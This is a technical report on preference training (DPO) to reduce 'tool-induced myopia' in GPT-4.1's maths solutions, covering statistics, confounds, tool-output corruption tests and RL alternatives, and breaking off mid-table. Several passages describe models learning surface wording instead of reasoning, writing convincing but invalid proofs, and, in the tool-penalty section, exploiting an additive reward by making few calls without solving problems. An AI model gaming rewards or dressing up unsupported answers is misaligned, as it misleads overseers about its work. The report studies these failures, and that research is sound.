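Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning dashboard, so they could not write their own loss function. According to OpenAI's guide to direct preference optimization, the service trains only on one-turn conversations, and the preferred and non-preferred messages must each be the last assistant message. A solution with several tool calls does not fit this format if every call and output is a separate message.

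The code release from Megagon Labs builds the training file from three text columns: the problem, the chosen response and the rejected response. This suggests that each solution, including its code and outputs, was entered as a single assistant message. OpenAI's guide does not mention any way to mask part of a message, so the code outputs probably counted in the loss as if the model had written them. Microsoft's *Direct preference optimization (preview)* describes a similar service on its Azure cloud platform that allows tool messages within the two compared responses, but it does not explain whether those messages count in the loss.

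The missing mask should do less harm here than in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, because outputs before the edit cancel completely in the margin and outputs after it mostly cancel. In the earlier example of unmasked training, a useless 60-token output appeared only in the rejected solution and shifted the margin by 3.0. Suppose the same output came after the edit in both solutions, and its log-probability fell by 5.8 in the chosen one and 6.0 in the rejected one. The margin would shift by only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

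### Training settings and the number of pairs

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained for one epoch (one pass through the pairs) with β = 0.5, a batch size of 4 and a learning-rate multiplier of 0.2. These settings gave the best results on the 82 development problems. OpenAI accepts β from 0 to 2, and Microsoft gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5, so 0.5 is a fairly cautious choice. The multiplier scales the platform's base learning rate, so the actual rate cannot be worked out from it. The actual rate matters because Xiong and colleagues found that a learning rate a few times too high made their model's reasoning collapse.

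With only 82 problems, good settings are also hard to tell from lucky ones. If a model solves 27% of them, the sampling error is nearly 10 points either way. The researchers do not say which of their measures they used to choose the settings.

OpenAI's guide recommends SFT on some of the preferred responses before DPO, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues do not describe such a step. It may be less necessary here because GPT-4.1 wrote the chosen solutions itself. However, it was given the instruction when it wrote them, and the prompts in the training file seem to contain only the problem. If so, DPO has to teach the model to write such solutions without the instruction.

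Neither the paper nor the notes to the code release give the number of pairs, but other figures allow a rough estimate. About 600 problems were available, so one solution to each, with four rewrites per solution, would give at most 2,400 pairs. But GPT-4.1 under the same instruction was right only about a quarter of the time on the evaluation problems. At that rate, about 150 of the training problems would have a correct solution, which gives at most 600 pairs.

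The solution must also contain code, because otherwise there is no span to rewrite. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 ran code on 25.9% of the evaluation problems. If the same share of the 150 correct solutions contained code, about 39 would be usable and the maximum would fall to around 155 pairs. The team could have obtained more by making several attempts per problem or requiring the model to use the interpreter.

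With four pairs per batch, 155 pairs would give about 39 model updates and 600 pairs would give 150. Many of the pairs would also be similar, because the four pairs from each problem share a chosen solution and two of them differ only in how GPT-4.1 reworded the same span. This is little data for learning how to construct arguments, but it could be enough to bring out an ability the model already has.

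Other researchers have little time left to repeat the training on the same platform. OpenAI closed the fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, two months before Fatahi Bayat and colleagues published the study at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. GPT-5, the judge in the study, shuts down on 11 December 2026. Existing customers who still qualify can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, and GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions shut down on 14 January 2027. A replication will probably need an open-weight model, which would let researchers mask the outputs and inspect the probabilities directly.

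### What else differs between the two solutions

Keeping the code and the answer fixed removes many unwanted differences, but the rewriting introduces new ones.

The suggested phrases are the most obvious, and they probably appear in many of the rejected spans and few of the chosen ones. They are realistic enough, since they resemble phrases the annotators found in real myopic solutions, such as "one checks numerically". The tool-augmented solution in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' opening figure uses nearly the same wording. But these phrases are not a reliable sign of myopia.

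The spans also differ in length, because removing a derivation usually shortens a span. In the invented pair, the chosen continuation is about twice as long as the rejected one. Length affects the loss because log-probabilities are summed over tokens. Suppose the chosen span has 200 tokens, the rejected span has 60, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The margin rises by 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.6) = 0.7, even though the model has not learned to favour derivations over shortcuts on any token.

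Formatting could also reveal which solution was rejected. The rewriting prompt requires LaTeX, but the one-sentence instruction for chosen solutions does not. If GPT-4.1 normally uses some other notation, LaTeX would distinguish the rewritten solution from the chosen one.

The edited text may also fit badly with what follows, because GPT-4.1 wrote the original span while solving the problem but wrote the replacement to fill a gap in an existing solution. For example, if the edit removes an inequality that a later passage calls "the inequality above", the broken reference shows that the solution was edited.

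The requirement to preserve results may also produce an unusual mistake. A full solution to the six-integers problem includes the intermediate result n ≤ 6. A rewrite that has to keep this result might claim that the computation suggests n is at most 6. In Gemini's real myopic solution, the only bound on n is the limit of the search, and Gemini never justifies stopping there. A model trained on the rewrite would learn not to state a bound without proof, which is a different fault from overlooking the need to prove one.

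Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call their rejected samples "naturalistic", but they do not report comparing them with myopic solutions that GPT-4.1 wrote without being asked to.

### How a model could learn the wrong lesson

With β = 0.5, the loss is the same whether the model reaches a margin of 1.0 by making each of the 200 tokens in a derivation about 1% more likely or by making one phrase in the rejected span 7.4 times less likely.

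The phrase "a straightforward numerical check shows that" is probably easier to learn than the derivations, because it can recur across the whole dataset while each derivation belongs to a particular problem. Every pair that contains the phrase pushes the model in the same direction, and a model is more likely to learn such recurring features in a short training run.

Learning the phrase could also reduce how much the model learns from the rest of the pair. If training cuts the phrase's probability to 5% of its original value, the margin rises by about 1.5 and the weight on the pair falls from 0.50 to 0.18. Later updates from that pair are then just over a third as strong as they were originally.

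A model that learned only to avoid these phrases might read the output `(3.0, 2.0)` and write, "It follows that the minimum is 3." The proof would still be missing, but its absence would be harder to notice. GPT-5 already tends to substitute a result for a derivation without comment, so this training could make a weaker model's myopia look more like GPT-5's. A model that learned only to write more might add several paragraphs of explanation without supplying the proof.

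DPO can teach style. OpenAI's guide lists chat messages "with the right tone and style" among DPO's best uses, and Microsoft recommends it especially where tone, style or content preferences matter and there is no clear correct answer.

However, style and reasoning are not completely separate in a model that writes one token at a time, because once it has written "To prove it", a proof is the most likely continuation. Learning to start a proof may be all the model needs if it can find the inequality, but otherwise the same opening may lead to something that only looks like a proof. The training could therefore improve proofs on easier problems while making invalid proofs more convincing on harder ones, and an average over all problems would hide the difference.

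The rewriting also allows some variety, because the phrases in the prompt are only suggestions and GPT-4.1 wrote two versions of each span. A simple count of how often each phrase appears on each side would show how serious the problem is.

### Testing for surface cues

In the recipe, wording and reasoning always change together. For the minimum of x + 4/x², there are four possible combinations.

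| | Wording of a proof | Wording of a numerical check |
|---|---|---|
| With derivation | "The three terms multiply to 1, so their sum is at least 3." | "A numerical check shows a minimum of 3, and the terms multiply to 1, so their sum is at least 3." |
| Without derivation | "It follows from a standard inequality that the minimum is 3." | "A numerical check shows that the minimum is 3." |

The training pairs contrast a derivation worded like a proof with a numerical check that has no derivation. For new problems, researchers could write a derivation that mentions a numerical check and a confident sentence without a derivation, make them about equally long, and measure how training changed the probability of each. The model should favour the derivation if it learned to value reasoning, and the confident sentence if it learned wording. This test requires no further training, only access to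 the probabilities that the model assigned before and after DPO.

To remove the difference between edited and original text within each pair, GPT-4.1 could also paraphrase the chosen span, keeping every step and using the same temperature and notation as for the rejected one. Some of these paraphrases could include the suggested phrases, so that the phrases no longer identify the worse solution.

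Length is harder to equalise. The rewriter could replace the missing derivation with a longer discussion of the existing output, but the model might then learn only to avoid that kind of padding. It would be better to make the rejected span sometimes shorter than the chosen one and sometimes longer. If a model trained on these pairs improved as much as one trained on the original pairs, length could not be the main cause of the improvement.

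The most convincing test would use bad solutions that the model produced without being asked to. Researchers could have GPT-4.1, or an open-weight substitute, continue a solution several times from the point just after the program's output, without the rewriting prompt. Mathematicians or a judge model would then mark which continuations justify the answer and which only report the output. The two solutions in each pair would still share the same code, output and correct answer. Yuan and colleagues branch from a shared point in a similar way, but they label the branches by whether the task succeeds rather than by the argument.

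Natural pairs would be more expensive than rewritten ones, and the judges would sometimes label them wrongly. A weaker model might also write too few complete derivations to fill a training set. But a few hundred natural pairs would be enough to test the existing method by measuring how often the model trained on rewritten solutions favours a natural derivation over a natural shortcut.

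## What the reasoning pairs changed

After training on these pairs, GPT-4.1 left out fewer of the reference steps, and GPT-5, the judge, preferred its solutions to the untrained version's. But the process reward model (PRM) passed a smaller share of its solutions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-4.1 on PyMath's 1,000 evaluation problems: without the code interpreter, with the interpreter, with the interpreter and a one-sentence instruction to treat outputs as hints, and with the interpreter after DPO. All figures in the table are percentages.

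| Version | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate against the plain tool version | PRM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| Tool | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| Tool and instruction | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Tool and DPO | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

The trained version has the best figure in every column except the last. But the miss rate changed only modestly, by about one in every 30 steps of the reference solution.

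The win rates are easy to misread because they may not all be measured against the same opponent. The paper describes the instruction as raising the win rate from 45.6% to 52.7%, but 45.6% is the plain tool version's score against the no-tool version. If 52.7% is a score against the plain tool version, the right baseline is 50%, because a model compared with itself would win half the time. The instruction then gained 2.7 points and DPO 8.2. If the opponent was the no-tool version, the gains would be 7.1 and 12.6 points, but the paper's comparison of DPO's 58.2% with the no-tool version's 54.4% would be invalid because the two scores would have different opponents.

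The trained model also did better than the prompted version that had written its chosen examples. It solved 2.5 percentage points more of the problems and missed 2.8 points fewer of the steps. This may be because the researchers kept only examples with correct answers. It may also be because DPO trains on the difference between two solutions, so it can make a model exceed the chosen examples in whatever distinguishes them from the rejected ones. That could be fuller derivation, or it could be length and wording, which also differed.

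### How much of the change could be chance

The paper gives no margins of error for these results. The standard errors in the next table were calculated for this report from the published percentages, assuming the runs are independent.

| Measure | Change from the plain tool version after DPO | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.6 | 2.0 |
| Win rate, compared with 50% | +8.2 | at least 3.0 |
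| Miss rate | −3.3 | 2.6, if solutions vary by about 30 points |
| PRM accuracy | −2.6 | 3.1 |

The gain in accuracy is six problems in 1,000. In an unmatched comparison, the true effect of training could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4.5. Both versions attempted the same problems, so a matched comparison could be more precise, but the gain would still be very unlikely to be significant. It would be significant at the 5% level only if the trained model had solved six new problems and failed none that it solved before training. Seven gained and one lost would not be enough, and two runs of a model that samples its answers would probably differ on many more problems than that.

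According to the abstract, the method improves accuracy. The gain reported in the paper is 3.0 points over the no-tool version, or about 1.5 standard errors. GPT-4.1 had already gained 2.4 of those points from the interpreter before any preference training.

The win rate is the best-supported result. The trained version solved 276 problems and the plain tool version 270, so the judge can have compared at most 270 pairs in which both answers were correct. With 270 pairs, a 58.2% win rate is 2.7 standard errors above an even split, which is unlikely to be chance. The paper does not report the number of pairs, and with fewer than about 140 the result would no longer be significant. The evidence for ranking the trained version above the no-tool one is much weaker, because the gap between 58.2% and 54.4% is smaller than its standard error of over 4 points, and the two scores come from separate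 comparisons.

The calculation for the miss rate depends on how much individual solutions vary, and the table's figure of 30 points for this variation is a guess. These margins also account only for the choice of problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report one trained model, and a second training run on the same pairs might produce a somewhat different one.

### Why the process reward model passed fewer solutions

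DPO training lowered the tool-augmented model's PRM accuracy by 2.6 points, from 85.9% to 83.3%. The paper's discussion compares the 83.3% only with the no-tool version's 88.6% and concludes that DPO "does not fully recover step-level correctness", which wrongly suggests a partial recovery.

The PRM passed 232 of 270 solutions before training and 230 of 276 afterwards, so rejections rose from 38 to 46. (All four published percentages give whole numbers of solutions at these totals, which suggests that the PRM graded every correct solution.) The eight extra rejections could easily be due to chance. If the decline in the pass rate is real, it has several possible explanations.

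The trained model may write more steps, which would give the PRM more chances to reject a solution. If every step had the same small chance of rejection, 20% more steps would explain the whole decline. Solutions probably did get somewhat longer, because the chosen spans in the training pairs were usually longer than the rejected ones.

The two versions also solved different problems. Suppose both solved 210 of the same problems, and the PRM passed 180 of each version's solutions to them. It would then have passed solutions to 52 of the 60 problems that only the plain version solved, and to 50 of the 66 that only the trained version solved. A 76% pass rate on the newly solved problems, which may well be harder, would be enough to explain the trained version's lower total.

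The additional steps could also contain real mistakes, because a model that has learned to derive its results will sometimes attempt a derivation it can't complete. The prompted version, which was instructed to derive its results, had almost the same PRM accuracy as the trained one (82.9%). The prompted version wrote the chosen solutions, so the trained model may have learned that version's mistakes along with its fuller arguments.

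Finally, the PRM may be penalising an improvement. It can accept a bare report of a search, so replacing that report with a proof adds several steps it could mark as wrong and earns no credit for supplying the missing reasoning. PRM accuracy could therefore fall even if the training worked perfectly.

Reading the 84 rejected solutions across the two versions could settle much of this. That is not many more than the 70 solutions the researchers read by hand in their audit. If most of the rejected steps were valid, the decline would be a fault of the measure, but if they were wrong, training would have made GPT-4.1's arguments longer and less reliable.

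### Solutions that contain no code

Before training, GPT-4.1 ran code on only 25.9% of the evaluation problems. The paper does not report the rate after training. If the model ran code about as often on the problems it solved, most of the solutions behind these measures contained no code, and training on how to use a program's output might seem irrelevant to them.

Part of the change probably lies in how GPT-4.1 writes solutions in general, though the training could have affected only the solutions with code. In that case, their miss rate would have had to fall by 12.7 points, from about 50% to 37%, to lower the overall rate by 3.3 points. That would be below the 38.8% that GPT-5 achieved without tools. Similarly, if the comparisons without code split evenly, the trained version would have had to win 82% of those with code to reach 58.2% overall.

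The training method could teach the model to write out derivations in general, not only after running a program, because the pairs reward a fuller continuation over a shorter one and the loss doesn't restrict this preference to text that follows a program. Such a habit would be useful to readers, but it would not fix tool-induced myopia, which by definition involves a tool call. The researchers could check for it without new training by reporting the measures separately for solutions with and without code.

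### Is the proof valid, and did it produce the answer?

Whether GPT-4.1 now reasons with the tool and whether it writes fuller arguments are separate questions. Mathematicians often find a result numerically and then prove it. A model could likewise read `(3.0, 2.0)` from its search for the minimum of x + 4/x², take 3 as the answer, and then write a correct proof using the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means.

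That is enough for a reader who wants a proof, but not for one who relies on the derivation to check the program, because a model that writes its proof to fit a known answer might write an equally confident proof for a wrong answer.

Experts can judge the first question by reading solutions without knowing which version wrote them. They could mark the first unjustified step, if any, and say whether the solution proves its answer. This is better than asking only which of two solutions they prefer, since both may have the same gap. If experts did compare pairs and truly preferred the trained version 58.2% of the time, the test would need about 290 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. GPT-4.1 did not solve that many evaluation problems in a single run, so the test would need more problems or repeated attempts.

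Scores from automatic graders are a weak substitute. *H²R* (2026), which presents a reward for training mathematical reasoning, describes its process score as a measure of structural fluency rather than logical validity. Without a rule that gave wrong answers no reward, 34.2% of incorrect responses received high process scores. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues similarly assess the reasoning only in correct solutions. But checking the answer can't catch a faulty proof of a correct result, and this training might have made such proofs more common.

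### Changing what the tool returns

Answering the second question requires an intervention. In the minimisation problem, the software could change the program's output from `(3.0, 2.0)` to `(2.9, 2.1)` before the model reads it. A model that derives the bound itself should find that 2.9 is impossible, while one that builds its text around the output will probably report 2.9, with or without something that looks like a proof.

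In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 models. Their code task had 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. After each successful run, the software multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign. With a 10% error, for example, 3.0 could become 3.3, −3.3, 2.73 or −2.73.

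When the errors were between 1% and 100%, the models gave the false value as their answer 35.5% of the time on average. With errors of 101% to 10,000%, they did so 24.5% of the time. On problems that a model had solved without the tool in at least two of three attempts, the rate for the smaller errors was 33.5%, so inability to do the calculation was not the main reason. Over all problems, the rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

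Yang and colleagues examined the full reasoning of two Qwen models in code runs where the final answer used the false output. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs and stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. A grader who looked only for the correct derivation could have given credit for reasoning that the model didn't use in its final answer.

For six of the models, adoption of the false output was 40.2% when it came from a tool call but 1.8% when the user supplied it. The source of the number may not be the only cause, because the two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to tools and in how the exchange was structured. Even so, the result suggests that these models can check a number but often don't when it comes from their own program.

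To apply the test to GPT-4.1, researchers could take solutions up to the end of the first program, corrupt that program's output, and have the plain and trained versions continue from the same point. They should use problems that GPT-4.1 usually solves without the interpreter, because trusting the interpreter is sensible when the model has no other way to check. If the trained version accepted fewer false outputs and used its own derivation to correct them, it would be doing more than writing longer explanations.

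The existing pairs give little reason to expect a large effect. Both solutions in a pair contain the same output and reach the correct answer, so the training includes no examples of rejecting a program's output in favour of a derivation.

Training a model to distrust its tools could also go too far. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems with code. They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 cases and found that the reasoning contradicted the tool's result in 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions. In over half of these conflicts, the model kept its own conclusion. For every combination of four models and four datasets, the model ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of the errors.

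One example asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The squared distance equals (y + 1)² + 17, so the answer is 17. The program returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its reasoning.

These findings are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues checked wrong answers to multi-step problems for ignored results, while the corruption test supplied false results for simple calculations. A model could well both ignore correct results and accept false ones. An evaluation of the trained GPT-4.1 should therefore include correct outputs that contradict a mistaken derivation and false outputs that contradict a sound one. Telling the model to treat results "only as helpful hints" could help it reject false outputs but make it worse at using correct ones.

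### Taking the tool away

The four-version table doesn't include the trained model without the interpreter. If that model's miss rate also fell by about 3 points from the no-tool version's 48.1%, the training would have taught GPT-4.1 to write fuller solutions whether or not it had a tool. If the improvement appeared only with the interpreter, it would be more specific to using code. This comparison, too, should cover only problems that all the versions solved.

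*PRIOR* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for models that use code and an image-zooming tool. It tests each trained model on the same 6,431 questions with tools on and off, using the same decoding settings and scoring. A separate judge reads successful code outputs and the reasoning that follows them, including in responses with wrong final answers, and assesses how the model used the output. Sampling the trained GPT-4.1 model's responses in this way would also show what it does with program output on the roughly 72% of PyMath problems it gets wrong, which the win rate and miss rate leave out.

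*Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) finds that many apparent gains from tools occur on problems the model can already solve without them, so accuracy without the tool would need careful interpretation. Running the model several times on each problem without the tool would separate these problems from those it solves only with the interpreter.

A model can also fail without its tools because it keeps trying to use them, rather than because it reasons poorly. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, a model fine-tuned only on solutions that used tools was given a problem but no interpreter. It wrote Python anyway, invented the output and reasoned from it. It repeated this cycle more than 1,500 times until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens without giving an answer. The researchers recommend including text-only solutions in the training data to prevent this. By contrast, according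 to *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), models trained to use tools with a method called CARL matched their original versions on standard benchmarks without tools, and useless tool output reduced their performance only mildly.

A gentler test is to keep the tool but make its output less complete, as *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) does with a tool that analyses music. The output always contains enough information to answer the question, but the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the answer varies. Models were nearly perfect when the tool stated the conclusion, but they also followed conclusions that were wrong. When the tool gave measurements instead, requiring a single elementary reasoning step reduced accuracy by up to 43 points.

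A mathematical version of this test could give GPT-4.1 either the minimum of x + 4/x² or only the point where the derivative is zero. In the second case, the model would have to evaluate the expression and explain why the point is a minimum. If preference training had improved its reasoning with the tool, the trained version should lose less accuracy than the version without it as the tool's output leaves more for the model to do. Only the final answer needs grading, so longer explanations or different wording could not raise the score by themselves.

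### Do written steps affect the answer?

A model may not use its written derivation to produce its answer, even when the derivation is accurate. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this in two small Qwen3 models in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* Each problem was a chain of two to six lookups among invented facts, and the model wrote down the result of every lookup. They then ran the model on an altered problem in which one lookup had a different result. They copied the model's internal activations for that result into the original run, at the words where the model had stated the original one. If the model was using the written step, its final answer should change to a specific answer they had worked out in advance.

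In the activation test, the 4-billion-parameter model's answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same activations at a random position. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model the figure was 54.8%, and it fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six. The more common method, editing the text of a step and letting the model continue, gave 88.2% for the larger model, 11.4 points more than the activation test on the same items. Text editing therefore seems to overstate how much models use their written steps, perhaps because a model can reread the edited text and adjust its answer to match.

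These results may be too favourable for a tool-augmented model. In a lookup problem, the model has to find each result before it can find the next. But after a program has printed `[1, 2, 6]`, the answer to the six-integers problem is already in the text, so the model can copy it even if the proof that follows makes no sense.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) found that models rely less on their intermediate work when they can get the answer another way. In one task, a model traces the variables in a short Python function and then predicts its output. The researchers changed a value in the trace so that it implied a different output. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave an answer consistent with its own trace 74% of the time. Its answers were consistent with the trace both before and after the edit only 16% of the time, presumably because it could still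 work out the original answer from the function.

A similar edit could test the trained GPT-4.1. Suppose its solution to the six-integers problem proves that n ≤ 6, and researchers change the bound to n ≤ 2 before the model states its answer. If the model still lists the run that starts at 6 without comment, the bound had no effect on the answer. If it corrects the bound to match the program's solution at n = 6, it is using the output as evidence against a mistaken argument. Both responses end with the same correct sets, so someone would have to read the continuation to tell them apart. The more precise activation test needs access to a model's internals, so it would have to use an open-weight model.

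### Later attempts and other models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the GPT-4.1 result or another attempt to reduce tool-induced myopia under that name. Two studies from the same year used preference training on related faults.

Yang and colleagues built pairs of responses to the same corrupted search result, in which the chosen response resisted the false information and the rejected one adopted it. DPO on these pairs only slightly lowered the adoption rate in the three models they trained, from 83.1% to 78.4% for Qwen3-30B, from 68.8% to 67.4% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 67.2% to 66.1% for Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy with correct search results also fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points. These pairs targeted the fault directly, so the small effect is a reason to doubt that pairs with only correct outputs would do better. The result may not carry over to code, because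 a model can often recompute a number but has no comparable way to derive the name of a current officeholder.

Somov and colleagues had more success with a different target. They trained models to prefer answers that followed from an edited intermediate structure, such as a checklist or a trace, and report that the answers then changed with the edits substantially more reliably. This suggests that preference training can affect how a model uses its written steps, at least when the pairs reward answers that depend on those steps. The pairs for GPT-4.1 reward only the presence of a derivation. Researchers could combine the two ideas by corrupting a program's output and preferring the solution in which a valid derivation reveals the error. They would also need to include pairs where the output is correct and the preferred solution accepts it over a mistaken derivation, so that the model doesn't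 learn to ignore its tool.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained only GPT-4.1 because of limited resources, and list tests on other models and tools as future work. The public release from Megagon Labs includes the preference data, which makes a new experiment much easier. A model that runs code on most problems would be a better subject than GPT-4.1, because little of any improvement could then come from solutions without code. Several training runs on the same pairs would also show how much the results vary by chance.

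## Prompts, curated examples and reinforcement learning as alternatives

A developer can change how a model uses code without building preference pairs. The easiest way is to add an instruction to the prompt, but the one sentence that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried improved GPT-4.1's arguments less than DPO did and somewhat reduced its accuracy. Other methods train the model on example solutions or reward its own attempts. Their developers mostly wanted higher accuracy or shorter solutions and rarely measured how good the arguments were.

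### Editing the model's reasoning

*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) starts with DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason mainly in text. When asked to use Python, the model did so on about half of 100 test problems. Opening its reasoning with a sentence that proposed several Python calls raised this to 90%. But it still wasted many tokens, because it often worked through long calculations in text before running any code and then rechecked the code's results the same way.

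They corrected both habits by editing the model's solutions:

1. Where the model began a long calculation by hand, they inserted "It looks tedious, and we can use python code to simplify the reasoning" and opened a code block.
2. Where it began to recheck a result, they inserted "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations".
3. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 30 solutions edited this way. People placed the hints, because language models had not placed them precisely enough.
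4. The fine-tuned model attempted 820 more problems several times. The team discarded attempts with a wrong answer or either habit, and trained the original model again on the resulting set of 830 examples.

Training on the 30 examples made solutions about 30% shorter but barely changed average accuracy over five benchmarks, which rose from 77.5% to 77.8%. The larger set raised it to 81.3%. A version trained on 800 solutions that had only the opening sentence did just as well (81.8%), so the targeted hints mainly saved tokens. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with the targeted hints used 40% to 50% fewer tokens than that version.

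The hints also changed what the model used code for. With hints, 48.9% of its code checked results it had already worked out in text. The paper gives the share without hints as 68.2% in one passage and 82.4% in another. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the solutions justified their answers.

### Trust in the calculation and trust in the conclusion

The second hint seems to contradict Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' instruction to GPT-4.1 to treat code results "only as helpful hints". Chen, Dong and Dou, who developed Tool-Light, agree with Li and colleagues on this point and list overthinking after a tool result as a fault.

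Much of the conflict disappears once we ask what the model is doubting. When it reads `[1, 2, 6]` on the six-integers problem, it could question:

- **The arithmetic.** Python has already confirmed that 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11, and working it out again by hand adds almost nothing.
- **The program.** The code might test the wrong condition, as when Claude Opus 4 counted a pair of points that the definition excluded.
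- **The conclusion.** The search stopped at n = 1,000, so the list is complete only if something rules out larger values.

Li and colleagues discourage the model from doubting the arithmetic but deliberately leave it free to check the logic of its code. Tool-induced myopia is a failure to question the conclusion, so a model can accept every number Python prints and still prove that n ≤ 6. Doubting the arithmetic can also do harm, as in the distance problem where the program correctly returned 17 but the model answered 18.

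The distinction may be harder to maintain in training. Suppose a program finds that the minimum of x + 4/x² is about 3, and the model then proves it with the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The proof reaches 3 a second time without code, so a filter for needless rechecking could easily discard it. The 30 edited problems came from AIME exams, which require only a numerical answer, so the editors had little reason to protect such proofs. A model trained on the filtered solutions might learn the myopic habit of stopping after any output.

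Reading a sample of the discarded solutions would show how often this happened. The hints could also make the distinction explicit, for example by telling the model that the printed values are right but the search covers only n up to 1,000.

### Rewarding the final answer

Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own way of using code. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on solutions in which code had replaced manual calculations. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reuses these examples and reports that there are 2,000 of them. The model then attempted problems with a live interpreter and received a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

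| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | – |
| Examples with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Text only, with 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Examples with code, then 400 steps of reinforcement learning | 67.0 | 49.3 |

Reinforcement learning with the interpreter added 26 points on the 2024 exam, far more than the examples alone did. But the gain depends on the starting model. When Feng and colleagues started from a version of Qwen that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the trained model reached 72.5% and 54.3%. Li and colleagues list that starting model at 72.9% and 59.0% without tools.

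During training, Qwen2.5-32B's responses became about 40% shorter, from roughly 10,000 tokens to 6,000. By the end, nearly 98% of them contained code. The code also appeared earlier in the response and had almost five times as many lines as at the start of training. Feng and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to code replacing long calculations, but they did not check whether any derivations disappeared as well.

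In their main example, this use of code is sound. The task is to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked through the remainders by hand and got the wrong answer. Afterwards, it wrote a search that found 5694. There are only 9,000 four-digit numbers, so a program that checks them from the largest down is guaranteed to find the answer. But the same reward would also encourage a search on the six-integers problem, which has infinitely many candidates.

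A short calculation shows why the reward is indifferent to the argument. Suppose that, once the program has printed its result, the model adds a proof in a share p of its attempts. Let q₁ be its chance of a right answer when it adds the proof and q₀ its chance when it doesn't. The average reward is

p(2q₁ − 1) + (1 − p)(2q₀ − 1).

Training adjusts the log-odds of adding a proof, log(p/(1 − p)). As the log-odds rise, the average reward changes at the rate

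2p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀).

Training makes proofs more common only where they help the model get the answer right. If the proof makes no difference to the answer, the rate is zero and training does not push proofs to become more or less common. Suppose instead that p is 0.3, q₀ is 0.90 and q₁ is only 0.86 because a longer solution sometimes introduces a mistake or runs out of space. The rate is then about −0.017, and training makes proofs rarer.

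A penalty for moving away from the reference model would slow any loss of proofs. Feng and colleagues set this penalty to zero, and Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* to encourage exploration.

### Keeping the training stable

Bai and colleagues identify three causes of instability when a model trains with an interpreter. The software may miss a program or run it at the wrong moment, the interpreter's text differs from what the model would write, and a fixed limit on calls pushes the model towards repeating one style of solution. They therefore run code only when the model has finished a block, mask the interpreter's outputs, and raise the limit from two calls to four during training. They also drop the usual bonus for random variation, which can grow out of control when tool outputs add noise.

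Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 38,000 problems, averaged 52.7% over five benchmarks. (The paper reports 52.4%, but the five scores average 52.7%.) ToRL, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning with code, averaged 50.5%. This comparison tests all the changes together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

Bai and colleagues also looked at wrong answers, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' audit left out. Of 960 attempts at AIME problems, 615 were wrong, and in 36.0% of those every program had run without error. Bai and colleagues attribute these failures to code that runs but is flawed. They suggest that such code may be especially likely to mislead, because the model accepts the output and stops early. The mistake could also lie outside the code. By their figures, attempts in which all the code ran were more often right than those in which some code failed, at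 about 49% compared with 26%.

Training on answers alone can still produce a good argument. Tool-Light's model solved the AIME problem about the largest real part by numerical search. In a solution published by Bai and colleagues, their model derived the exact maximum by hand and ran Python only to evaluate a square root. One example can't show how often this happens. In geometry, where success depends more on setting up the problem than on calculation, access to code made little difference to accuracy even after training.

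### Penalising tool calls

An obvious way to stop models from overusing code is to reward them for using it less. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, multiply the reward for a right answer by a factor that falls as the number of calls rises. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls the model makes. When they added the two terms instead of multiplying them, the model learned to collect reward by making few calls without solving the problem.

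One version of the method compares the number of calls in each attempt, m, with the fewest calls that have produced a right answer to that question so far, n. The attempt's factor is sin(πm/(m + n)), or cos(πm/(2m + c)) if n is 0 and m is not. In the experiments with code, c was 3. The table applies these formulas to two right answers to the six-integers problem: a bare search that uses one call, and a proof that uses three calls to check its algebra and cases.

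| Fewest calls in a right answer | Bare search | Checked proof |
|---|---|---|
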